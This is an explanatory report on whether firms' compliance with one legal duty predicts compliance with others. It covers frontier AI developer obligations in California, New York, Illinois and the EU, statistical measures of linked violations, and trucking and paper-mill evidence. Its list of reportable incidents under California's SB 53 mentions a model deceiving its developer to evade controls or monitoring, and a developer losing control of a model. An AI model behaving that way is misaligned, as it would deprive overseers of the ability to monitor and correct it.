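# Does compliance with one rule predict compliance with others? Evidence from regulated firms and AI developers

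## The question and the duties AI developers owe

A regulated firm usually owes many legal duties, and its regulator can observe compliance with only some of them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now in this position. Since January 2026, California has required the larger ones to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anyone can look for the framework on the company's website, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether it reported every serious incident to the state or protects its models as the framework describes.

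A regulator can see whether a developer publishes its framework on time, but not whether it reports its incidents or keeps up its security measures. If careful and careless developers all publish on time, the regulator can infer nothing about those other duties from punctuality. If the developers that publish on time also tend to report their incidents, the regulator can send its few inspectors to the other developers. Most of the evidence on which case holds comes from industries with much longer records than AI has.

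### Terms

An *obligation*, or *duty*, is one requirement to do or avoid something, which a firm can meet or break separately from its other duties. One sentence of a statute can contain several. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. A developer that publishes its framework and then ignores it has met the duty to publish but broken the duty to comply.

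*Compliance* here means meeting a single obligation. *Selective compliance* means meeting one obligation while breaking another that applies at the same time, whether or not by choice. A company that forgot a filing counts, as does one that weighed the fine and decided not to file. A *detected violation* is a breach that someone found and recorded. If a developer has ten reportable incidents and reports only six, it has committed four violations. If an employee later exposes one of the four unreported incidents and it is recorded, there is one detected violation.

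A *substantive duty* concerns a firm's conduct or its outcomes. An example is the duty to apply the protections the firm promises in its own framework. A *reporting duty* requires a firm to give information to a regulator or the public. For example, a California developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An *audit duty* requires a firm to have an outside party examine its conduct or records. Illinois will impose one on large developers from 2028.

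### The expected-penalty account

The simplest economic account of compliance takes one duty at a time. A firm complies when

c < p × F

where c is the cost of complying, p is the chance that an enforcer detects and punishes a breach, and F is the penalty. The figures below are invented, except for the penalty, which is the maximum under SB 53.

| Duty | Cost of complying | Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the firm comply? |
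|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework | $0.1 million | 95% | $1 million | $0.95 million | Yes |
| Report an incident | $0.2 million | 10% | $1 million | $0.1 million | No |
| Maintain the promised security | $20 million | 30% | $1 million | $0.3 million | No |

The firm has the same managers and the same attitude to the law in all three rows, but it obeys one duty and breaks the other two.

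For the incident report, the trouble is detection. A missing framework leaves a visible gap on a website, whereas a regulator can't notice a missing incident report without already knowing of the incident. The firm would start to report if the chance of detection rose above 20%, which is the cost divided by the penalty. For security the same division gives 20, or 2,000%, so no chance of detection is high enough. A company that does spend $20 million on security isn't doing it for fear of a $1 million fine. (SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. A court that treated each week of a lapse as a new one would change the sum.)

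A larger penalty can make compliance cheaper than violation. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission can fine providers of AI models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a firm with a turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million. At a 30% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $90 million, which is more than the $20 million that security costs.

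Penalties can also link one duty to another. Under the amended RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, puts missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from a developer's own framework under the same penalty clause. The natural reading is that a developer already penalized for a missing framework faces a maximum of $3 million, rather than $1 million, if it later hides an incident. In the example, this raises the expected penalty for hiding the incident from $0.1 million to $0.3 million, which is more than the cost of reporting it, so the firm reports it.

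This account is a useful baseline, but it leaves out a lot. Companies also worry about customers, lawsuits and their own staff, they misjudge the chance of detection, and they break rules through confusion as well as calculation. If the factors that determine compliance with each duty vary independently from firm to firm, a good record on one duty doesn't help predict compliance with another. So a regulator who infers good security from paperwork filed on time is assuming that something in the company or the law connects the two.

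### The duties as of December 2026

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier AI developers. Only the Californian and European duties apply so far; New York's and most of Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. The three states use nearly identical definitions. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

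| Type | Duty | Who owes it | Where, and from when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | Follow one's own safety framework | Large frontier developers | California, 1 Jan 2026; New York, 1 Jan 2027; Illinois, 1 Jan 2028 | California: $1M per violation. New York and Illinois: $1M, then $3M |
| Substantive | Address risks of large-scale harm | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models | EU, Aug 2025; enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15M |
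| Substantive | Do not retaliate against safety staff who disclose dangers | All frontier developers | California, 1 Jan 2026 | No set fine; the employee can sue |
| Reporting | Publish the framework; send quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | California, 1 Jan 2026; New York, 1 Jan 2027 | $1M per violation; $1M, then $3M |
| Reporting | Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers | California, 1 Jan 2026; New York, 1 Jan 2027 | As above, for large developers only |
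| Reporting | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | All frontier developers | California, 1 Jan 2026 | $1M per violation, for large developers only |
| Reporting | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at risk | All frontier developers | New York and Illinois, 1 Jan 2027 | $1M, then $3M, for large developers only |
| Reporting | Document the model; publish a summary of its training content | All providers of general-purpose models | EU, Aug 2025; enforceable since 2 Aug 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15M |
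| Audit | Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois, 1 Jan 2028 | $1M, then $3M |

Smaller frontier developers must report incidents to the state, just as large ones must, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers. In the formula, F is therefore zero for smaller developers.

### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Its main requirement is a framework in which a large developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the protections it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must review the framework every year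 and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

SB 53 specifies the subjects a developer's safety framework must cover but lets the developer set the level of safety. The state can penalise the developer for not following its own framework. Before SB 53 required them, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail. A company with a vague framework has fewer ways to break it than a company with a precise one, so a clean record doesn't mean the same thing at every developer.

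Every frontier developer must provide a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, listing basics such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must separately send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

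Incident reporting is narrower than its name suggests. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

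Under this law, a developer need not report the theft of a model's weights if no harm follows. So if a regulator receives no reports from a developer, the developer may have had no incidents, may be hiding them, or may have had a security failure that the definition leaves out. The public knows even less, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the Office will publish anonymised, aggregated figures each year.

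The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, for example to the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the expected-penalty account, these rules raise p by making it more likely that someone exposes a breach of the other duties.

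California does not require AI developers to undergo audits. A State Assembly committee had amended the bill to require yearly outside audits from 2030, a delay that would have given the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted text has no such requirement. In September 2026 the state passed two further laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may audit AI systems. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*), although an audit can help limit a company's legal liability. On 18 November the state published recommendations for new safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but these are proposals for legislation and do not yet bind anyone.

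### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). It cut the maximum penalties in the earlier text from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and brought most of the duties into line with California's. Unlike California's law, the act requires large developers to register and has no whistleblower section. To prepare for enforcement, the state has opened a registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

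California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York will give them 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred, or know enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that reports to both states ten days after learning the full facts would comply with California's law but break New York's. This is selective compliance, but it may show only that the company worked to the slower deadline.

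The audit duty comes from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In the bill's engrossed text, neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, but not the separate section on incident reporting. An auditor testing the framework's procedures for handling incidents might well find an unreported one, but a clean audit wouldn't certify that the developer had reported every incident.

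All three state laws face some risk of federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Every provider must document its model for authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech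 giants*.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left the dates for model developers' duties unchanged.

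The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety and security, and others were about copyright and training data. A provider that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer risks a fine for the answer itself, so the Office can require providers to report on matters it can't observe.

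The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary and gives companies a framework for demonstrating that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, that X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta has not signed. (A separate voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, has more than 180 signatories.) Meta owes the same statutory duties as the signatories, and its refusal to sign breaks none of them. A study of compliance should therefore not count the refusal as a violation, or a signature by itself as compliance.

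## How the link between duties is measured

To measure the link between duties, researchers start with a table that has a row for each firm and a column for each duty. The firms in this table are invented.

| Firm | Publish the framework | Report incidents | Maintain the promised security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Kept | Broken | Not checked |
| Brandt | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Corliss | Broken | Not checked | Broken |
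| Dunmore | Does not apply | Kept | Does not apply |

Dunmore stands for the smaller frontier developers, which must report incidents to California but don't need a framework. Enforcement databases usually list only the cells marked "broken". A researcher who fills every other cell with a zero records Ashby as complying on security, which nobody checked, and Dunmore as complying with two duties it never had. Many of the false links described below come from those zeros.

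### Comparing two duties

Suppose that 1,000 firms owe two duties, A and B, and that inspectors find every violation.

| | Broke B | Kept B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke A | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Kept A | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The simplest measure is a pair of conditional violation rates. Of the 200 firms that broke A, 25% also broke B, compared with 6.25% of the 800 that kept A. A regulator that could inspect 200 firms for B would find 50 violations by visiting the firms that broke A, and about 20 by picking firms at random. Visiting only the firms that broke A would still miss half of the firms that broke B, because that half kept A.

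The *odds ratio* compares odds instead of rates. The odds of breaking B are 50 to 150 among firms that broke A and 50 to 750 among the rest, so the ratio is (50 × 750) / (150 × 50) = 5. A value of 1 means no link, and a value below 1 means that firms that break A break B less often. The odds ratio stays reliable when a database contains too many violators of one duty. With twice as many A-violators, 50 and 150 become 100 and 300, and the ratio is still 5. It is easily misread as a ratio of rates, but firms that broke A are four times as likely to break B, not five times. With only a few firms, one of the four cells is often empty, which makes the ratio zero or infinite. *CFA with binary variables in small samples* avoids this by adding 0.5 to every cell.

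The correlation coefficient for yes/no outcomes, called *phi*, runs in principle from −1 to 1. If a, b, c and d are the four cells, read from left to right and top to bottom, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

which here comes to 30,000 / 120,000, or 0.25. That sounds weak for a fourfold difference in violation rates. But a correlation of 1 would require exactly the same firms to break both duties, and 200 firms can't be the same as 100 firms. *Network constraints on the mixing patterns of binary node metadata* (2019) derives the limits. If p is the violation rate for each duty, and B is the duty that fewer firms break, the maximum is

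φ_max = √[ p_B(1 − p_A) / (p_A(1 − p_B)) ]

If 20% of firms break one duty and 10% break the other, phi can be at most 0.67. Its lower limit is just −0.17, which it reaches when no firm breaks both duties, as one would expect if firms could keep one only by neglecting the other. So a researcher who uses phi to look for substitution between two rarely broken duties will nearly always report little of it.

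Truck inspections in the United States are an extreme case. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's *New Prioritization Methodology* (2022) reports that about 10% of 4.9 million driver inspections found unsafe driving and about 0.14% found a drug or alcohol violation. Even if every inspection that found a drug or alcohol violation had also found unsafe driving, phi would be only 0.11.

Because phi depends on the rates of the two events, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that it isn't a particularly useful measure for yes/no events. The ratio of conditional rates has its own bias. *Characterization and reduction of variability in selection based on effect-size* (2016) compared the two measures on pairs of diseases and found that the ratio tended to be high for pairs expected to occur together rarely, while phi tended to be high for pairs expected to occur together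 often. A regulator that ranked pairs of duties by strength of link could therefore get a different order from each measure.

One way to avoid the cap is to assume that each yes or no reflects a continuous tendency, and that a firm breaks the duty when its tendency passes a threshold. The correlation between the two tendencies is called the *tetrachoric* correlation. The approximation in *CFA with binary variables in small samples* gives a value of about 0.48 in the example, nearly twice phi. The increase comes from assuming tendencies that nobody can observe, so it seems safer to publish the four counts as well.

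### Adding controls

Firms that break both duties may simply be in a hard industry. Regression deals with this by comparing firms that are alike in other respects:

log-odds of breaking B = b₀ + b₁(broke A) + b₂(size) + b₃(industry) + …

The exponential of b₁ is the odds ratio between A and B among firms of the same size and industry. Without controls, it would be 5, as before.

The right control variables depend on how the estimate will be used. A researcher testing whether breaking rule A causes a firm to break rule B should hold management quality constant, if it can be measured. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors should not control for it. If bad management causes both violations, a bad record on A helps predict violations of B, and controlling for management would remove the predictive information the regulator needs.

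Regression can also show whether one trait of a firm is associated with several kinds of violation. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) followed 1,365 large trucking firms from 2009 to 2022 and related each kind of violation to the same list of traits. With other measured factors held constant, fleets made up entirely of leased owner-operators, who drive their own trucks, had 32% more violations of the limits on driving hours and 27% more maintenance violations than fleets of employees. Unsafe driving violations did not differ. The researchers did not treat these associations as effects. Still, a trait like this would link two duties but not a third, and a single average across all pairs of duties would hide that difference.

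### Indices of specialisation

Criminologists have long studied whether offenders stick to one kind of crime, and individuals mostly don't. In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about companies. They argue that if a company breaks only one kind of rule, the cause probably lies in that rule (perhaps the company lacks the expertise to follow it), and enforcement should be specific too. If it breaks many kinds, the cause is more likely its culture or structure. They reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time and found that most examined only one or two types of offence, so the studies provide little evidence about the mix of offences companies commit.

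The *diversity index* measures how widely a firm's violations spread over different duties:

D = 1 − Σ s_k²

where s_k is the share of the firm's violations that fall under duty k. It equals the chance that two random draws from the firm's record land on different duties. Ten violations of one duty give 0, and two violations of each of five duties give 0.8. A firm with a single violation always scores 0, so researchers have to set a minimum number.

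The *forward specialisation coefficient* measures how much more often than chance a firm's next violation is of the same duty as its last. If 100 violations of duty A are each followed by another violation at the same firm, and A accounts for 25% of all next violations, we would expect 25 of the 100 to be followed by another violation of A. If 40 are, the coefficient is (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. A coefficient of 0 means that repeats are as common as chance predicts, and 1 means complete specialisation, where the next violation is always of the same duty.

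Both indices leave out firms that have never broken a duty, which can reverse the apparent link between duties. In the table of 1,000 firms, 250 broke at least one duty. Among those 250, firms that broke A broke B 25% of the time, while firms that kept A broke B 100% of the time, because a firm that kept both would not be among them. Someone working only from a list of violators would conclude that breaking A protects against breaking B, but in the full table, firms that broke A were four times as likely to break B as firms that kept A.

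### One hidden tendency

With hundreds of duties, comparing pairs becomes unmanageable. Latent-trait models, also called *item response theory* (IRT), replace the pairs with a hidden tendency that raises or lowers the chance of many violations at once. Psychologists developed them for exams, where one ability drives the answers to many questions. For firms, the formula is

log[ p_ik / (1 − p_ik) ] = β_k + α_k θ_i

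Here p_ik is the chance that an inspection of firm i finds a violation of duty k. θ_i is the firm's hidden tendency to violate, which is 0 for an average firm. β_k sets how common the violation is, and α_k sets how strongly p_ik depends on θ_i.

If β = −2.2 and α = 1, an average firm has a 10% chance of a violation, a firm with θ = 1 has a 23% chance, and a firm with θ = −1 has a 4% chance. If α is only 0.2, the firm with θ = 1 has a 12% chance, barely above the average firm's 10%. A regulator who finds a violation of a duty with such a low α learns very little about the firm's compliance with its other duties.

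The basic model gives each firm one θ and treats violations as independent once θ is fixed, so any link between two duties must come from θ. Whether compliance with one duty predicts compliance with the others therefore depends on how many θs are needed to fit the data and how closely those θs correlate. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) set out the alternatives for truck safety. A firm might have several unrelated tendencies, such as one for driving and one for maintenance, or several correlated ones. Or, in a *bifactor* model, one general tendency affects every violation and narrower tendencies account for what is left over.

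### The truck-safety trial

FMCSA has scored trucking and bus companies since 2010. Its system sorts roughly 900 types of violation into categories such as unsafe driving, driving hours and vehicle maintenance, and experts helped to set a severity weight for each type. The agency ranks each company against others with a similar number of inspections or violations, and it directs warnings, inspections and investigations at the worst. In a review that Congress ordered in 2015, the National Academies found the system defensible but recommended that FMCSA build a latent-trait model within two years, and adopt it if it identified the companies that needed attention well. Under that model, the data, combined at first with expert opinion, would determine how much each violation counts.

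In a small trial that accompanied the recommendation, *Item Response Theory Example Using Motor Carrier Management Information System Data* (Spertus, 2017) fitted the formula above to 865 companies with at least 100 vehicles each, using 35 types of unsafe-driving violation. The resulting θ was almost the same as a plain count of violations per inspection. Its rank correlation with crashes per mile was 0.23, which left most of the variation unexplained. Spertus called it a toy model, and it can't settle the question of dimensions because all 35 violations came from one category. It also assumed that every α was positive. With a single θ, that makes every pair of violations positively linked, so the model could not have detected substitution even if the companies were practising it.

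FMCSA finished its own, much larger study in 2019 and rejected the model in FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023), for five reasons:

- The model tended to pick out small companies with few inspections and little time on the road. When the agency applied its existing rules on minimum data, the model gave results similar to the old system's.
- It made no adjustment for miles driven or number of vehicles in the unsafe-driving category, and the companies it picked there had much lower crash rates.
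- Most companies and members of the public would not understand it.
- A company could not compute its own score, or see which violations had hurt it.
- It took four weeks to run, against two days for the old system.

The complaint about miles driven looks like a fault of the version FMCSA fitted, since Spertus had already suggested using miles instead of inspections as the base for these violations. The complaints about transparency are harder to answer, because a company that can't work out why its score is bad can't easily improve it, even if the score is accurate. Transport Topics' *Transportation Experts Divided on FMCSA’s Rejection of IRT* reported that complexity was the agency's main reason for rejecting IRT and that experts disagreed about the decision.

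None of the five reasons concerns whether one dimension was enough. The nearest evidence is a factor analysis from the same study, which grouped violations by how they occur together. As FMCSA described it, drug and alcohol violations were closely associated with unsafe driving, especially reckless driving. Maintenance violations split into defects a driver could spot by walking around the truck and those only a mechanic would find. This is some evidence against a single tendency, but violations can form clusters and still share a general factor. Miller (2017), in *A Multivariate Time-Series Examination of Motor Carrier Safety Behaviors*, gives a reason to expect more than one tendency. Drivers control some of these behaviours more than their companies do, so the three kinds of violation should not all rise and fall together. Data on 484 large companies matched the predictions Miller drew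 from this reasoning.

(For comparison, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) did run such a test, on AI models' answers to safety benchmarks. It took three factors to explain 77% of the differences between models, and no single safety score could stand in for them. Those are traits of models, however, and not of the companies that make them.)

FMCSA used the factor analysis to redraw its categories and announced in *Enhanced Carrier Safety Measurement System (SMS)* (2024) that it would adopt the new ones. As of June 2026, its *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) still listed the seven old categories.

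### False links from uneven detection

Researchers have data only on detected violations, including in the studies of paper mills and Dutch chemical companies. Uneven detection can make compliance with different duties appear linked when it is not.

Suppose that 20% of firms break duty A and 10% break duty B, and that the two are completely independent. Half the firms face a 90% chance of detection on each duty, perhaps because they are near the regulator's office. The other half face a 10% chance. With 10,000 firms, the records look like this:

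| Chance of detection | Firms | A violations on record | B violations on record | Firms with both on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5,000 | 900 | 450 | 81 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 82 |

The true rate of B violations is 10% both among the 1,000 firms with an A violation on record and among the other 9,000. But B violations are on record for 82 of the 1,000 (8.2%) and 418 of the 9,000 (4.6%). The odds ratio is about 1.8, which would be statistically significant with this many firms. The recorded rates differ because most firms with an A violation on record are in the closely watched half, where B violations are also more likely to be detected. Within each half there is no link: B violations are on record for 9% of closely watched firms and 1% of the others, whether or not they have an A violation on record.

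In general, when the true violations are independent, the covariance between the two records is

p_A × p_B × Cov(d_A, d_B)

where d_A and d_B are a firm's chances of detection on each duty. Poor detection does no harm here as long as it is equally poor everywhere. The false link can also be negative. If half the firms face 90% detection on A and 10% on B, and the other half face the reverse, then B violations are on record for only 1.8% of firms with an A violation on record, against 5.4% of the rest. It would look as though firms specialise, when it is the inspectors who do.

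### Targeting and other distortions

With *targeting*, regulators deliberately inspect some firms more than others. FMCSA uses past violations to choose which companies to inspect, so a company with a bad record on one duty is more likely to get an inspection, which may reveal breaches of another. Suppose a regulator checks compliance with B at 60% of the firms with a known A violation, but at only 20% of the others. If 10% of both groups break B, the regulator will record B violations at 6% of the first group and 2% of the second. Targeting can also happen during a single traffic stop. The National Academies noted that speeding often leads to a roadside inspection, and an officer who has stopped a truck for speeding can also check its brakes.

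Targeting can still be reasonable. In a 2014 test that FMCSA cites, the companies it had targeted later had 79% more crashes, relative to their size, than the active companies it had not. Crashes are a much better check on the scores than further violations, because states report crashes whether or not an inspector had planned a visit.

Differences in firm size also produce false links between duties. Suppose each site has a 5% chance of breaking rule A and, independently, a 5% chance of breaking rule B. A firm with 20 sites has a 64% chance of breaking A at least once, and the same chance of breaking B. If half of all firms have one site and half have 20, about 60% of the firms that broke A also broke B, compared with 21% of the others. The usual correction is to count violations per site, per vehicle or per inspection. This can reverse the apparent effect of size. In the National Academies'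 study of 2009 to 2022, a doubling of a company's size was associated with 14% fewer unsafe-driving violations per truck. The choice of denominator also matters. If speeding triggers inspections, the number of speeding violations per inspection is a poor measure of how often a company's drivers speed.

Duties that don't apply cause a similar problem when a researcher enters them as zeros. Imagine two duties that apply to the same 1,000 firms out of 10,000. Each of those 1,000 firms has a 20% chance of breaking each duty, independently of the other, so 200 break the first, 200 break the second and 40 break both. There is no link among the 1,000 firms, but with all 10,000 in the table, 20% of the firms that broke the first duty also broke the second, compared with 1.6% of the rest. Rules on hazardous cargo also apply in relatively few cases. FMCSA found violations of them in 10.4% of the roughly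 270,000 inspections where they applied, while there were 4.9 million driver inspections.

The same fault is sometimes counted under more than one rule. Inspectors were citing the same defect under different rules, or under several at once, which was one reason FMCSA proposed merging 973 types of violation into 116 groups. Scores built from company documents have a worse version of this problem. If a researcher gives a company points for publishing a security policy and then scores its security by reading that policy, the two scores will agree because both record whether the policy was published. Some scoring of AI companies carries this risk.

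Chance, by contrast, mostly hides real links between duties. The National Academies pointed out that a brake light can fail just before an inspection at even the safest company. A record based on two or three inspections is largely luck. According to the National Academies, FMCSA's system had enough data to score only about 200,000 of 550,000 active companies.

### Remedies

If the regulator picks firms to inspect at random, a bad record on A no longer makes an inspection for B more likely. But random selection doesn't equalise the chance that an inspection finds a violation. A firm that hides its violations well will look clean on every duty, and a firm that hides them badly will look bad on every duty, so the false link in the detection example can remain. Random inspections are also an expensive way to find rare violations. At the rate in FMCSA's data, 10,000 inspections would find about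 14 drug or alcohol violations.

A joint inspection covers all the duties in one visit, so firms don't appear to specialise in certain violations merely because different inspectorates watch different firms. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration has six types of roadside inspection, each covering only some of the rules, and the National Academies recommended modelling each type separately because pooling them could create or hide correlations. But joint inspections can make violations of different duties look more closely linked than they are, because thorough inspectors find violations of all kinds that hurried ones miss. Assigning inspectors at random and comparing only firms that the same inspector visited reduces this problem.

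*Detection-controlled estimation* tries to correct the records afterwards. It rests on the identity

P(violation on record) = P(violation) × P(detection, given a violation)

The researcher writes one equation for the chance that a firm violates a duty, using features such as its size and costs, and another for the chance that an inspector notices the violation, using features such as the inspector's experience and workload. The researcher then finds the coefficients that make the actual records most probable. To study two duties, the researcher fits the equations for both together and estimates the correlation between the parts of the two violation equations that the firm's known features don't explain. If the detection equations are right, this correlation measures the association between violations of the two duties, separate from the effects of detection.

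The method needs something that affects detection but not violation, such as the random assignment of inspectors. Even then, inspection records alone don't determine the true violation rate. Suppose thorough inspectors record violations of rule A at 18% of firms and hurried inspectors at 2%. These records could mean that 20% of firms are in breach and the inspectors catch 90% and 10% of them, or that 18% are in breach and the inspectors catch 100% and about 11%. Determining the true rate requires an outside assumption, such as that the best inspectors miss nothing. If some firms are also better at hiding all kinds of violations, in ways that no variable captures, the method will overestimate their compliance with every rule.

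The National Academies proposed a related method for trucking companies, in which a company's hidden safety level could also affect how often it was inspected. The model would estimate how strongly the two are correlated and adjust the scores accordingly. It would not correct for violations that inspectors miss.

Researchers can follow the same firm over time, instead of comparing different firms, and check whether its record on B gets worse in the years when its record on A does. This removes the effect of anything fixed about the firm, such as its location or industry, but not the effects of targeting or of changes that hit every firm at once. A firm with a new A violation may get more inspections the next year, which can raise its recorded B violations even if its compliance hasn't changed. As an example of a change across firms, violations of the driving-hours rules fell substantially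 after electronic logging became mandatory for American trucks in late 2017.

Comparing each firm only with itself over time can also remove the differences between firms that a regulator wants to know about. In the National Academies' data on large trucking firms, stable differences between firms made up more than half of the variation in violations of the hours rules, and more than 70% in the other five measures of violations and crashes. If some firms are careless about everything year after year, their record on one duty is a good guide to their record on the others, but this kind of comparison will find no link.

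## What records of regulated firms show

Few studies compare how the same plant or company complies with different rules. Two of the most direct, which cover American paper mills and steel plants in the 1980s, reach different conclusions, although the economist Wayne Gray worked on both.

### Paper mills

A mill that pulps wood usually runs its own power plant, has to treat its waste water and works with hazardous chemicals, so it must comply with air, water and workplace-safety laws. Gray and Shadbegian (2004), in *When and Why do Plants Comply?*, followed 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990 to find out which complied with the air rules. They counted a mill as compliant in a given year only if Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records showed no lapse in any quarter. By that standard, mills complied 76% of the time.

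They then tested whether a mill's record in three other areas helped to predict its air compliance.

| Other area | Measure of the mill's record | Correlation with air compliance | Air compliance at the best possible record, compared with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pollution | Share of years, 1985–1990, with a discharge above the permitted level | −0.075 | 11 percentage points higher |
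| Workplace safety | Share of the year's inspections that found a violation | −0.116 | 14 percentage points higher |
| Toxic chemicals | Pounds released per $1,000 of goods shipped, 1987–1990 average | −0.094 | No detectable difference |

All three correlations are small, and they are negative because the measures count violations or releases. The last column comes from a logistic regression that compares mills of similar age, size, technology and ownership. The odds of complying with the air rules were 1.9 times as high for a mill that never broke its water permit as for one that broke it every year. For the safety rules, the odds ratio was 2.2.

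The gaps of 11 and 14 points are between mills at the two ends of the scale. A more typical difference between mills, one standard deviation, corresponds to about 3 points for water and 5 for safety. By comparison, mills that made pulp were 17 points less likely to comply with the air rules than mills that didn't. Adding all three records to the regression raised its pseudo-R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect prediction, from 0.070 to 0.086. A regulator with too few air inspectors would do somewhat better by starting with the mills that had water and safety violations, but would still send inspectors to many mills that were complying.

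Gray and Shadbegian suggested that compliance with air, water and safety rules might be correlated because some plants have a "culture of compliance". Regulators punish plants that break rules in these three areas, so a plant whose managers generally do what regulators require should do better in all three. The Toxic Release Inventory, which supplied the figures on chemicals, requires plants to disclose what they release, but the pressure to release less comes from publicity. Managers who reliably follow regulators' orders won't necessarily respond to that pressure.

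This third comparison provides little evidence about compliance with reporting duties, however. A mill that released a great deal and disclosed every pound complied fully with its duty to disclose, but the measure can't distinguish it from a mill that released as much and reported only after being pressed.

The water data allow only a limited test of the cultural explanation. EPA's water records began too late to cover the whole period, so Gray and Shadbegian gave each mill a single average for 1985 to 1990 and used it to explain air compliance in the early 1980s as well. With one average per mill, they could show that some mills do better than others on both duties, but not that a mill's air compliance gets worse when its water compliance does, as one would expect if a careless manager took over.

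Anything that stayed the same at a mill for a decade, and that the regression left out, could produce the same result. One candidate is the state where the mill stood. State agencies did much of the enforcement, and they may have differed in how fully they entered it in the federal databases, so mills in a diligent state could have more air and water violations on record without behaving any worse. (The regression also has 1,160 observations but only 116 different water records, which makes the water result less certain than the number of observations suggests.)

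The safety data vary from year to year, but they don't fit well with a lasting culture of carelessness at some mills. Differences between mills accounted for less than 10% of the variation in safety violations, which is roughly what chance would produce with 12 years of data for each mill. If some mills were habitually careless, the same ones should have failed inspections year after year. The small differences may partly reflect how violations were measured. Gray and Shadbegian entered a zero for every mill that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) did not inspect that year, which would hide some of any lasting differences. Still, temporary problems at a mill would explain the link between air and safety compliance about as well as a lasting culture would.

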